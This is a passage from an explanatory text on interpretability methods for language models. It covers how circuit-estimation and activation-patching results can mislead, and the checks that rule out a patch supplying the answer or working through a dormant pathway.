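Other methods estimate a good circuit without guaranteeing the best one. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) estimates which part of a model, at a chosen size, has output closest to the full model's. It found that a small part, mostly from the early layers, could reproduce the probabilities of the most likely next tokens. Estimating makes the search practical, but the method could miss a circuit that exists.

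### When the patch does the work

A successful patch may also mislead if it contains the answer, because the model then no longer needs the circuit that the researchers want to test. The currency question and the Japan control in the paired test reduce this risk. Researchers can also apply the patch and then disable the layers that look up the capital. If the model still answers "Washington", the answer probably came from the patch.

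A patch can also produce the right answer through a pathway that is dormant in normal use. Makelov and colleagues, cited by Geng and colleagues, found that this can happen when researchers patch only some directions of a vector. In that case, the model has connections that can produce the answer, but it never performs this computation without the patch. The same concern applies to steering with very strong vectors.

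A patch is less likely to work through a dormant pathway, one the model doesn't normally use, if it keeps activations within their normal range. Researchers can also check whether the patch activates the same later parts of the model in the same order as on solved questions. Because an unused circuit didn't run on the failed question, evidence that the model uses it has to come from questions it solves without a patch. If disabling the circuit makes the model fail those questions, and activating it with a patch makes the model solve the failed one, a dormant pathway is a much less likely explanation. If the model never solves the task in any form, researchers can't run this test, and a successful patch shows only that the weights can produce the answer with outside help.
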